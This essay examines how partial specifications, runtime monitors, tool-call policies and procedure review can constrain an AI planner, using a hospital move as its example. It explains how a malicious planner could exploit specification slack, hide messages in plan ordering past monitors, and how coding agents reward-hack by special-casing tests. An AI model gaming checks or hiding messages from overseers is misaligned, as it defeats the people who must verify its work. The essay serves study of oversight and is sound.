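Today, the hospital could state part of the managers' unwritten wishes precisely. For example, they don't want a dying patient to spend his last hours in a corridor. The hospital could require that patients on the end-of-life list go straight from one room to another, with no planned wait of more than five minutes. A program can check the schedule against this rule, but the rule doesn't cover a patient who unexpectedly starts dying on Saturday afternoon.

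The hospital also wants families to be able to find their relatives on Sunday night. A program could check that the plan includes an information desk with an up-to-date list of beds, but a plan that put the desk in the old building would also pass. To prevent people from copying medical records, the hospital could require that the plan give no one new access to them, but someone could still use an account that already has access.

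Each written rule captures part of what the managers want, and questioning like TiCoder's could extend it to cases they recognize once they see them. Complete specifications exist mainly for tasks made up of formal objects, such as network messages or theorems, and even there people sometimes write down the wrong one. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal guarantees for a whole plan that affects the physical world. The hospital's plan can therefore be checked only for feasibility and against a growing list of partial specifications. The rest of what the managers mean must still be judged by people, or by AI evaluators that may interpret the same words differently.

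## How much security do invariants and other partial specifications give?

A hospital that can write down only part of what it wants can still enforce that part. Suppose every order to move a patient goes through a *monitor*, a small program that checks each order against the hospital's rules before passing it on. If the planner orders a ventilated patient out of intensive care before a nurse and a working ventilator are waiting at the new bed, the monitor blocks the order. It does so whether the planner forgot the rule, misread a message or wanted the patient to die. The monitor therefore enforces the rule against every strategy, as malicious security requires.

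### Safety and liveness

A monitor can't enforce every kind of requirement. The ventilator rule is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. The requirement that every patient eventually reaches a bed in the new building is a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this distinction exact. They treat an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states and a property *P* as the set of executions that satisfy it. If σᵢ stands for the first *i* states of σ, their definitions are as follows:

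- *P* is a safety property if, for every σ outside *P*, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ is outside *P* for every continuation β.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ is in *P*.

A breach of a safety property therefore happens at a particular moment and cannot be repaired later. A liveness property has no such moment, because if the hospital has moved nobody by Tuesday, it could still move everyone on Wednesday.

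Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part of *P* excludes any execution that reaches a point after which *P* can no longer hold. The liveness part excludes executions that violate *P* without ever reaching such a point, such as one in which the hospital could always have completed a move but never did.

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that only watches and halts can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor sees a single execution and can't look ahead, so it has to recognize a violation from the steps so far and the one about to happen. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop.

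A monitor cannot always tell whether a plan breaks a secrecy rule. For example, a planner might encode a patient's diagnosis in the order of the transfers. To detect this, the monitor would need to know which order the planner would have chosen for a patient with a different diagnosis, and it sees only the order the planner did choose. It can enforce stricter rules instead, such as denying the planner access to diagnoses, but these also rule out some harmless plans.

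Monitors can enforce more properties if they can hold back actions and insert their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties and some that are neither. For example, the monitor could hold all the transfer orders for a ward until the planner has also booked the nurses, then release everything together.

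### Three rules for the hospital

Suppose the hospital wants to enforce these rules:

| Rule | What the monitor can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| No ventilated patient leaves before a nurse and a working ventilator are waiting | Block the transfer | Check equipment that nobody has reported on |
| Every occupied ward has a senior nurse | Block an order that would send the last one away | Keep a nurse from falling ill |
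| Every patient is in a new bed by six on Sunday evening | Notice that the move is late | Stop the clock |

The ventilator rule works only if the monitor sees every relevant step and can stop it, and the planner cannot alter the monitor. Schneider sets out these conditions for all monitors. For instance, if the planner can also telephone a porter, a patient may leave without any order reaching the monitor.

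The move may also stop wherever the monitor blocks a step, so patients must be able to wait safely at that point. They can usually do so on the ward but not in the lift, so the monitor should check the whole journey before it begins.

The rule about senior nurses would have blocked the plan that sent all of them to the new building by Saturday noon. However, the monitor controls only the planner's orders. The hospital can therefore guarantee that no order removes a ward's last senior nurse, but it can't guarantee that every ward always has one.

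The deadline is a safety property too, because nobody can undo a breach once six o'clock has passed. An idle planner would violate it, contrary to the claim in the software newsletter Computer Things that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. Schneider uses a similar time limit to show that monitors can't enforce every safety property, since time keeps passing after a monitor halts the program.

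The hospital could avoid this problem by preparing a simple backup schedule, which the monitor starts while there is still time to finish it. Suppose 96 patients need the bed lift, which takes six an hour. If none has moved by 2 a.m. on Sunday, the monitor must start the backup then, because it needs 16 hours. If 60 have moved, it can wait until noon. The monitor must also block any step that would make the backup unworkable, such as sending away the only staff who can operate the lift. The backup is a reference program, but it only has to be acceptable, so people can write it even if they couldn't write the AI system's better plan.

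### Business records and dishonest employees

Companies have long protected their accounts from dishonest employees without writing down every decision an honest employee would make. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this practice into a model of computer security. They argued that earlier work had concentrated on secrecy, the military's main concern, and neglected data integrity, which mattered more to businesses. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarizes their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

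The Clark–Wilson model works as follows:

1. The company states invariants for its records, for instance that the accounts balance, and checks that they hold at the start.
2. Employees can change the records only by running approved programs. Someone certifies beforehand that each program turns valid records into valid records.
3. The computer keeps a list of who may run which program on which records. The list divides tasks so that nobody can complete a fraud alone, and whoever certifies a program may not run it.
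4. Each transaction adds an entry to a log that nobody can erase.

The protection in the first two steps rests on a proof by induction. Let *V* be the set of valid records. If the initial records are in *V*, and every approved program *T* gives a result *T*(*s*) in *V* for every *s* in *V*, then the records stay in *V* after any number of transactions. This holds regardless of which transactions the employees choose, in what order, or why.

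Valid records can still be false. For example, the accounts may balance while the warehouse is empty. Separation of duty is meant to prevent this. One employee orders the goods, another confirms that they have arrived, and a third pays only if the order, the delivery note and the invoice match. A buyer who invents a delivery therefore needs a warehouse colleague's help. The model doesn't specify which supplier an honest buyer would choose, so a buyer can still favor a friend who charges too much.

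The hospital could treat its controlled drugs the same way. The planner would order a transfer of morphine, a pharmacist in the old building would release it, and a nurse in the new building would count it on arrival. The division of duties fails if they collude. It would also be weak if copies of one AI model did all three jobs, since a model that had learned to steal morphine might do so in every role.

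### Written policies for AI agents

AI agents act through tools, which are programs that send email, make payments or change bookings. A monitor can therefore check each tool call before it takes effect.

Villa and colleagues apply their security game to this kind of access control. In the game, an attacker tries to make a result fail the test φ. Depending on the version, the attacker may tamper with the training data, inspect the finished model, send it questions, or insert text into the material it reads. They describe φ as "not implementable", so a monitor can't simply compute it.

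Their solution is to split φ into two conditions, such as harmlessness (φ₁) and helpfulness (φ₂). One component proposes a result that should meet φ₂, and another passes it on only if it meets φ₁. They prove that if each component is complete and secure for its own condition, the combination is complete and secure for both. If φ₁ is a written policy, the second component can be an ordinary program, and enforcing the policy doesn't require a definition of helpfulness. The paper has no measurements, though.

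*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds and tests a monitor that requires a signed permit for every tool call. Under the paper's banking policy, a permit to send money covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. The agent must have checked the balance first, and the recipient can't come solely from an untrusted source such as a document the agent has read. This last condition targets *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Each agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after every blocked or suspicious action. After three such actions the score is 0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27, and the monitor cuts the agent off.

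*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from policies in ordinary language. A language model converts each sentence into rules, using a fixed vocabulary of conditions, and an ordinary program then checks that the rules can work. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. In a separate test without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

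Both groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with prompt injections. Yu and colleagues also tested customer-service agents, measuring how many of their changes to bookings and orders broke the policy:

| Test | Successful attacks or violations without the monitor | With the monitor | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | Down 7.2 points |
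| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| NOMOS, banking attacks | 46.5% | 0% | Down from 79.2% to 70.8% |
| NOMOS, airline policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | Up from 39.2% to 47.6% |
| NOMOS, shop policy | 30.8% | 6.9% | No significant change |

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) offers an explanation for the improvement on airline tasks, based on similar experiments. In those experiments, an agent that broke the policy could change the records so that the task became impossible to finish, and a monitor that blocked the change gave the agent another chance. The airline improvement was statistically significant only when success meant completing the same task two, three or four times.

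The loss of usefulness can be much greater. On AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat program Slack, Yu and colleagues' compiler replaced an ineffective rule with a stricter one. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on names or addresses it finds in messages, which the stricter rule forbids. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) warns that developers may respond to overly narrow policies by turning the protection off.

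These results depend on the policies at least as much as on the monitors. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao trace most of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o to gaps in the policy or to goals that require a written answer but no tool call. They also wrote their policies from the benchmark's task descriptions, so unexpected requests would probably cause more wrongful refusals. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, a clause missing from both the rules and the scoring program has no effect on either violation rate.

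Calls that look harmless individually may also form a harmful sequence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites attacks of this kind that succeeded more than 90% of the time. A monitor can detect some of them by recording earlier steps. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only needs to record whether a file has been read. More detailed rules may depend on the content of earlier messages, which an attacker may be able to write.

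The attackers in these experiments were outsiders who planted text, not hostile AI models. The monitors' guarantee that no tool call breaks the policy doesn't depend on trusting the model, so it would also hold if the model were hostile. The attack rates of zero might not carry over, because they show only that the policies covered the harms these outsiders attempted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the monitor to future work.

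The hospital would also need a developer or administrator to write the rules. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most reliable monitors use rules written in specialized languages that only developers or administrators can use, while rules from ordinary users mostly rely on the model to check its own behavior. The nurses who know which rules matter would have to explain them to the person writing them, who might misunderstand.

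### Correcting a program with its own answers

A monitor can block a wrong step but can't supply the right one. For some mathematical functions, however, a partial specification is enough to recover correct answers from a faulty program. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed this in 1990 with a method called *self-correction*.

Suppose all that users know about a function *f* is that it is linear, meaning that *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, and sums wrap around to 0 at *n*, like the hours on a clock. A fixed program *P* is supposed to compute *f* but is wrong on 1% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To find *f*(*x*), the user picks a random number *r* and computes

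*P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*).

If both answers are right, this equals *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*), which is *f*(*x*). The number *r* is equally likely to be any input, and so is *x* + *r*, because adding *x* only shifts *r* around the clock. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability 1%, and at least one is wrong with probability at most 2%. So the result is right with probability at least 98% for every *x*, even if a saboteur deliberately made *P* wrong on that *x*.

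For example, let *n* be 101 and *f*(*x*) = 7*x*. The correct value of *f*(20) is 140 − 101 = 39, but *P* returns 40 for this one input. If the user picks *r* = 50, *P* correctly returns 86 for 70 and 47 for 50, and 86 − 47 = 39. Only two of the 101 possible choices of *r*, 0 and 20, give a wrong result, because both require the user to ask for *P*(20).

Repetition makes the method more reliable. If each trial is wrong with probability 2%, the majority of five independent trials is wrong about one time in 13,000, and the majority of eleven about one time in 37 million.

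Users can also test whether *P* is good enough to correct. They pick random values *x* and *y* and check that *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) = *P*(*x* + *y*). If *P* passes nearly every time, it agrees with some linear function on nearly all inputs, but that function may be the wrong one. A program that returns 8*x* instead of 7*x* passes every test, and self-correction still returns 8*x*. If users also have one trusted value, such as *f*(1) = 7, they can compute *P*(1 + *r*) − *P*(*r*), get 8, and reject the program. However, linearity and the value of *f*(1) together determine *f* completely, so these users have a full result specification.

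The method also fails if the program's answers depend on earlier questions. A program that remembers the question *x* + *r* when it receives *r* can subtract *r* to find *x*, and then change its second answer to produce any result. It could also answer correctly during the tests and start giving wrong answers afterwards. Users can prevent both by resetting the program after every question. With a language model, they would put each question to a fresh copy that has no record of the others.

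Resetting the planner would not make its plans correctable, though. Self-correction needs an equation that relates the answer a user wants to the answers to random questions, and nobody knows one for hospital plans.

### Consistency when nobody knows the answer

Even when people can't correct an AI system's answers, they may know how the answers should relate to one another. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such relations to test models on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions, where the right answer is often unknown. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

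In 2024, Paleka and other researchers measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader could sell the model a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if its party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a profit of at least 20 cents. The researchers found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Consistency can therefore help people compare forecasters before the events take place, at least if none of the models is trying to pass the test dishonestly.

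The hospital could check the planner's estimates in this way. Oxygen consumption adds up across wards, so if separate copies of the planner estimate 40 liters a minute for one ward, 60 for another and 120 for the two together, at least one estimate is wrong. But if the true figures are 40, 60 and 100, a planner that always halves them would report 20, 30 and 50, which are consistent, as were the outputs of the program that returned 8*x*. Measuring either ward's consumption would reveal this error. If the planner halves only the second ward's figure, it reports 40, 30 and 70, which are also consistent, and the hospital will find the error only if it measures that ward.

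## What can a malicious planner do within the rules of a partial specification?

A planner that reports only half of one ward's oxygen consumption can still satisfy the rule that the figures must add up. It is using *slack*, the freedom a specification leaves to someone who satisfies it. Unlike a specification that dictates every step, a partial one always leaves some slack, and this is the main drawback of specifying less. The resulting harm is usually small if the planner only makes mistakes, but it can be very large if the planner is malicious.

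### Blind choice and hostile choice

Suppose a million plans pass the hospital's checks, and 10,000 of them, or 1%, contain a serious harm that the rules don't cover. A fallible planner doesn't notice these harms, so it chooses among the permitted plans more or less without regard to them and picks a harmful one about 1% of the time. A malicious planner looks for a harmful plan and needs only one. Even if it could do no better than examine permitted plans at random, its chance of finding a harmful one among the first *k* would be

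1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is 63% for 100 plans and more than 99% for 500.

Extra rules therefore help less against malice than against error. If a new rule excludes 90% of the harmful plans, the risk from the fallible planner falls to about 0.1%, but the malicious planner can still choose from 1,000 harmful plans.

The malicious planner can also choose the worst plan the rules allow. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 allowed plans delay one patient's medicine by an hour, and the last one cuts off the oxygen to a ward. A rule against the delays would prevent almost every accident that a fallible planner might still cause, but a rule against cutting off the oxygen matters far more when the planner is malicious. A hospital that fears malice should therefore start by ruling out the most severe harms, including those that would almost never happen by accident.

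Researchers can exploit an incomplete specification in the same way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science project. Its instructions leave many decisions open, and some requirements are unwritten, such as not calculating hundreds of statistics about subgroups and then analyzing the most surprising one. At the usual significance threshold, a test for an effect that doesn't exist gives a false positive 5% of the time. An agent that runs 100 such independent tests and reports the most significant result will report a false positive 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), even though every calculation is correct.

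An automatic filter may not catch everything that the reviewers' rules miss. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter much weaker than the model itself can reliably tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

### The choice of a plan can carry a message

A plan can also leak information without harming any patient on the day of the move. If 2²⁰ (1,048,576) plans pass the checks, the planner's choice of one can convey 20 bits, as much as the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. The recipient only has to see the plan and know the code. In general, a choice among *N* permitted plans can convey up to log₂ *N* bits, so log₂ *N* is one way to measure slack.

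The hospital's 400 patients can be put in 400! possible orders, so the choice of order can convey log₂(400!), or about 2,886, bits, enough for some 360 characters of text. Even if the rules were so strict that only one order in a billion billion passed the checks, the choice could still convey more than 2,800 bits. A malicious planner could therefore use the timetable to leak part of a medical record to a contractor who had a good reason to receive the timetable, even if every transfer was safe and on time.

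Cryptographers call this a *subliminal channel*. Gustavus Simmons introduced the idea with a story about two prisoners who may write to each other only through a warden. The warden reads every letter to stop them from planning an escape. Simmons showed that several schemes for signing and authenticating messages would let the prisoners hide a second message in an innocent one.

### How cryptographers remove the choice

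Encryption normally requires random numbers, because otherwise an eavesdropper could tell when someone sends the same message twice. The sender's computer picks these numbers, so tampered software can pick them in a way that leaks secrets. Each number is valid on its own, so the recipient can't object to it. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) cites a proof by Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway that widely used protocols, including the one that protects web traffic, are vulnerable to such tampering.

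One remedy is joint coin tossing, as in the GMW compiler, which prevents either party from controlling the random numbers. Bellare and colleagues instead recommend removing the random choice. They designed encryption in which the key, the message and its place in the sequence determine a single valid ciphertext. Tampered software therefore can't substitute a different ciphertext that still decrypts correctly to the same message.

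Unique outputs aren't always acceptable, though. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that cleans the network traffic of an AI data center. Many messages contain a field the sender may fill freely, such as the starting number of a connection. Predictable values would close this covert channel but also help attackers hijack connections, so the device uses numbers from a joint coin toss. It also changes when messages leave, because timing can carry information too.

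Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz proposed a third remedy, the *reverse firewall*, a machine between a user's computer and the outside world that modifies the messages passing through. The firewall must not break the protocol when the computer works properly. When the computer doesn't, the firewall must preserve the protocol's security and stop the computer from leaking information.

ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key method, shows how a firewall can change a message without reading it. The recipient publishes two numbers *g* and *h*, and the sender's computer encrypts *m* with a random number *r* as the pair (*g*ʳ, *m* × *h*ʳ), keeping only remainders after division by a fixed prime. The firewall picks its own random number *s* and multiplies the two parts by *g*ˢ and *h*ˢ. The result is

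(*g*ʳ⁺ˢ, *m* × *h*ʳ⁺ˢ),

an encryption of the same message with the random number *r* + *s*. For example, let the prime be 23, *g* = 2, *h* = 8, *m* = 4 and *r* = 4. The computer sends (16, 8). With *s* = 5, the firewall multiplies by (9, 16) and passes on (6, 13), which also decrypts to 4. Whatever the computer tried to say through its choice of *r* is gone, and the firewall never needed the secret key.

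*True2F* (2018) applies the idea to the small tokens people use to log in to websites. The token and a firewall produce each signature together, so a tampered token can't hide a secret in the signature. But re-randomizing can't repair every kind of misbehavior. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen write in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* that work on reverse firewalls typically assumes the tampered device still does its job.

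### What would this cost the hospital?

The hospital could adopt a version of each remedy. Its version of unique outputs would be a standard form for plans. Suppose each of the 400 departures may take place at any minute within its own 16-minute window. The planner can then convey 4 bits per patient through the choice of minute, or 1,600 bits in all. If every patient must leave at the start of the window, the planner can't convey those bits, but some patients wait longer at the lifts.

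A standard form could go further and permit only one plan, such as the fastest, with ties broken by patient number. This would remove all the slack, but it would also prevent the planner from using its judgment, for instance to accept a one-minute delay so that a frightened child could travel with a sibling.

Choosing a plan at random is the counterpart of joint coin tossing. The reviewers have to use their own program to draw from all the plans that pass, because a malicious planner asked for 100 plans to draw from would submit 100 harmful ones. This brings the risk back to 1%, but the reviewers get a typical permitted plan, which may be far worse than the one a good planner would have proposed.

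Jessica Taylor described a compromise, called *quantilization*, in 2016. The hospital would rank the permitted plans by a written measure, such as total waiting time, and draw one at random from the best fraction *q*. If a share *h* of all permitted plans is harmful, the chance of drawing a harmful one is at most *h*/*q*, so a smaller *q* gives better plans by that measure but a weaker guarantee. When *h* is 1%, drawing from the best half gives a risk of at most 2%, and drawing from the best tenth gives at most 10%. The best hundredth could consist entirely of harmful plans, for instance if they save time by skipping a precaution that nobody wrote down.

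A second party could also rewrite the plan, as a reverse firewall rewrites messages. If the patients form 40 groups of ten and the order within each group makes no difference, a simple program can shuffle each group. This removes log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits per group, or about 870 of the 2,886 bits. An ElGamal firewall can rely on a proof that the old and new ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, but nobody can prove that two patients are interchangeable. An honest planner may have put one patient first because that patient becomes confused after dark, and the shuffle would undo this.

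Another AI system could rewrite more of the plan, but it would have slack of its own. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz designed their firewalls so that a user can place several in a row and stay safe if just one works correctly. A row of AI planners wouldn't have this property, since the last one could reintroduce a harm the others had removed.

Rounding and shuffling also do little to prevent harms in the substance of a plan. If the planner sends all the senior nurses to the new building by Saturday noon, rounding every departure time will not change that. Choosing at random from all permitted plans limits such harms, but it reduces quality the most.

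### Coding agents and loose tests

The example compares a planner that ignores unwritten harms with one that seeks them out. Experiments with coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) suggest that current models often fall between the two. Developers usually check such software with tests, which are a partial specification because a program can pass them all without doing what the developer wants. An agent that gets a good score without doing the task is *reward hacking*.

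In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents impossible tasks to measure how often the agents cheated. They took standard programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written description, for example by requiring a function to return 5 where the description implies 4. They told the agents to follow the description and report flawed tests, so any agent that passed must have cheated. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

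In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the short problems with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%, so cheating doesn't simply rise or fall with ability.

Agents also cheat when they could do the task honestly. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build predictive models. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that raised the score on the visible test data but was useless on new data. Two also had a real pattern to learn, and in the third, the honest result was to find none. The agents exploited the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. Six of the seven agents showed in most of the clear cases that they had recognized the problem.

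A search for high scores can produce the same result even if it starts with honest work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler (a program that translates code for a processor). The compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later replaced it with a table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

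Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but failed in combination. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also points out that failing hidden tests is not evidence of reward hacking on its own. But a developer who saw only the visible results would have been misled whether or not the failure was deliberate. The worst gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, which is worrying for a plan with thousands of parts.

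Difficulty and unclear requirements also seem to encourage cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models, all of which had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every model tested tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though only nine of its problems were ambiguous.

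These agents cheated to get a passing score, and there is little sign that they intended harm. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents admitted all 55 of their cheats, although Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned any of theirs beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rule-bending in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses during internal use. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. A malicious model would have a reason to conceal such a goal, so this is weaker evidence about malice than about carelessness. Still, the blind planner's 1% is probably too optimistic for a capable AI system under pressure to pass, even one that means no harm.

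### What reduced the cheating?

Several simple changes had large effects. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models problems with faulty tests, along with a written policy against cheating and a tool for reporting faults. The table compares this with changes in the other experiments:

| Experiment | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
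|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5, short problems | Stricter instructions | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5, software projects | Option to stop and call a human | 54% | 9% |
| Ghosh, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | One added sentence | 37% | 2% to 13% |
| Gomez, eight models | Policy and reporting tool | 23.6% | 5.3% |
| Thaman, 13 models | Better-protected test environment | 6.5% | 0.8% |
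| Prasad and colleagues, seven agents | Warning against shortcuts | 60.2% | 54.0% |

In the first five rows, success at honest work fell slightly or not at all. Of the four sentences Ghosh tried, the most effective told the model not to write special cases for the tests. The others said that someone would review the work or that the session was being recorded. The option to stop helped OpenAI's models much more than it helped Claude Opus 4.1.

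Most of these changes depend on the model's cooperation, so a malicious planner could ignore them. An instruction, a policy or a reporting tool helps a cooperative model that would otherwise take a shortcut to pass, because it states some of the intended semantics or gives the model an acceptable way to fail.

Neither protecting the test environment nor hiding the tests requires cooperation. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary problems. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents more tests, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but rose by 25 points for the compiler.

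The hospital's reviewers could likewise keep some of their rules secret so that a planner couldn't tailor its plan to the exact wording. But an honest planner would sometimes break a rule it had never seen, and every rejection would reveal something about the rule. The secret rules would also have to come from the same people who wrote the public ones, so a plan that caused a harm none of them had thought of would pass both sets.

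## Can reviewers check the planner's procedure instead of its plan?

The hospital can specify how a planner should arrive at a plan, even though it can't specify which plan is right. It can list the records to consult, the alternatives to compare, the calculations to show, and the choices to fix before seeing any data. Reviewers then treat a skipped step as a fault, whatever the finished plan looks like. With a written protocol, people can say exactly when the planner departs from it, as a definition of malicious behavior requires.

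### A procedure for the hospital move

Suppose the hospital adopts these steps:

1. Before it receives any patient records, the planner submits a formula for scoring schedules, and the managers approve it.
2. The planner takes bed numbers, rosters and lift times only from files that hospital staff have signed.
3. It sends each patient's proposed transfer time to a nurse who knows the patient, and answers every objection in writing.
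4. It scores at least three schedules that move the wards in different orders.
5. It submits the schedule with the best score, or explains in writing why it prefers another.

The hospital's own computers hand out the files and log each request, so the planner can't invent the log. A commitment fixes the formula in step 1, and reviewers can rerun the scoring in step 4, much as PeerReview's witnesses rerun a server's program.

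Step 1 comes first because anyone who picks the formula after seeing the schedules can use it to pick the plan. Suppose schedule A has 900 hours of waiting and 6 high-risk transfers, and schedule B has 700 hours and 9 transfers. The formula adds the hours to *w* times the number of transfers, and the lowest score wins. If *w* is 50, A scores 1,200 and B scores 1,150, so B wins. If *w* is 100, A scores 1,500 and B scores 1,600, so A wins. A planner that already has both schedules can get either result by choosing *w*, and it could probably defend either value.

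Programs can check most of these steps for every patient, but only a person can tell whether an answer really deals with a nurse's objection. Suppose there are 400 answers and the reviewers have time to read 60, chosen at random. If the planner brushed off 20 objections, the reviewers have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If it brushed off only one, their chance is 15%, and they would have to read 380 answers to raise it to 95%. A malicious planner would therefore brush off only the objection that matters to it. The hospital can do better by sending each answer back to the nurse who objected, because that nurse is the most likely to notice an evasion.

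### What courts ask of company directors

American company law relies heavily on procedure, partly because judges don't want to run businesses. When shareholders sue over a decision that lost money, courts in Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, apply the *business judgment rule*. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, the court doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. The main exception is a decision so bad that no sensible business person could defend it.

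*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by Delaware's Supreme Court in 1985, is the best-known case in which directors lost this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, the head of the railcar company Trans Union, had negotiated its sale for $55 a share when the shares traded at around $38. The board met on a day's notice and approved the sale in two hours. The directors heard a 20-minute talk from Van Gorkom, saw no valuation of the company and did not read the merger agreement.

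The court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves. It did not find that they had acted dishonestly or that $55 was too low. It sent the case back for a judge to work out what the shares had been worth, and the parties settled for $23.5 million. In dissent, Justice John McNeilly argued that the directors knew the company well enough to judge an offer quickly. Reviewers who check an AI planner's procedure can likewise penalize it for skipping analysis it didn't need.

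Since the ruling, boards have commonly bought a "fairness opinion", a letter in which an investment bank states that a price is fair, although the court said the law does not require one. The bank often earns part of its fee only if the sale goes through, so the letter is better evidence that the board took advice than that the price was fair.

The business judgment rule also begins by presuming good faith. If directors stand to gain personally from both sides of a deal, Delaware courts normally drop the presumption and make them prove that the deal was entirely fair, including its price. Courts therefore return to judging the result when they have most reason to suspect the people who made the decision. By the same reasoning, reviewers who suspect their planner would have to judge its plan as well as its procedure.

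### How well preregistration works

*Preregistration* is the scientific counterpart of fixing the formula first. Researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data, so they can't run 100 tests and report the one that happened to come out significant. They may still run other analyses, but readers can tell that these weren't planned.

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their main outcome in advance, only two did. Other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

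Psychology has a stricter version, the *registered report*, in which a journal accepts a study before the results exist. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers could be choosing the format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the gap.

Ordinary preregistration seems to do less. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others and found no difference in the share of positive results, although the preregistered studies typically had larger samples. Abel Brodeur and colleagues studied almost 16,000 test results from economics experiments and found no evidence that registration alone reduced selective reporting, but registration with a detailed analysis plan apparently did. Researchers with a vague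 plan can still choose most of their analysis after seeing the data.

Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal and found that 25 had departed from their plans. Only one of those 25 disclosed every departure. Ben Goldacre's team found misreported outcomes in 58 of 67 trials in five top medical journals. The registrations were public, but they have no effect unless somebody compares them with the papers.

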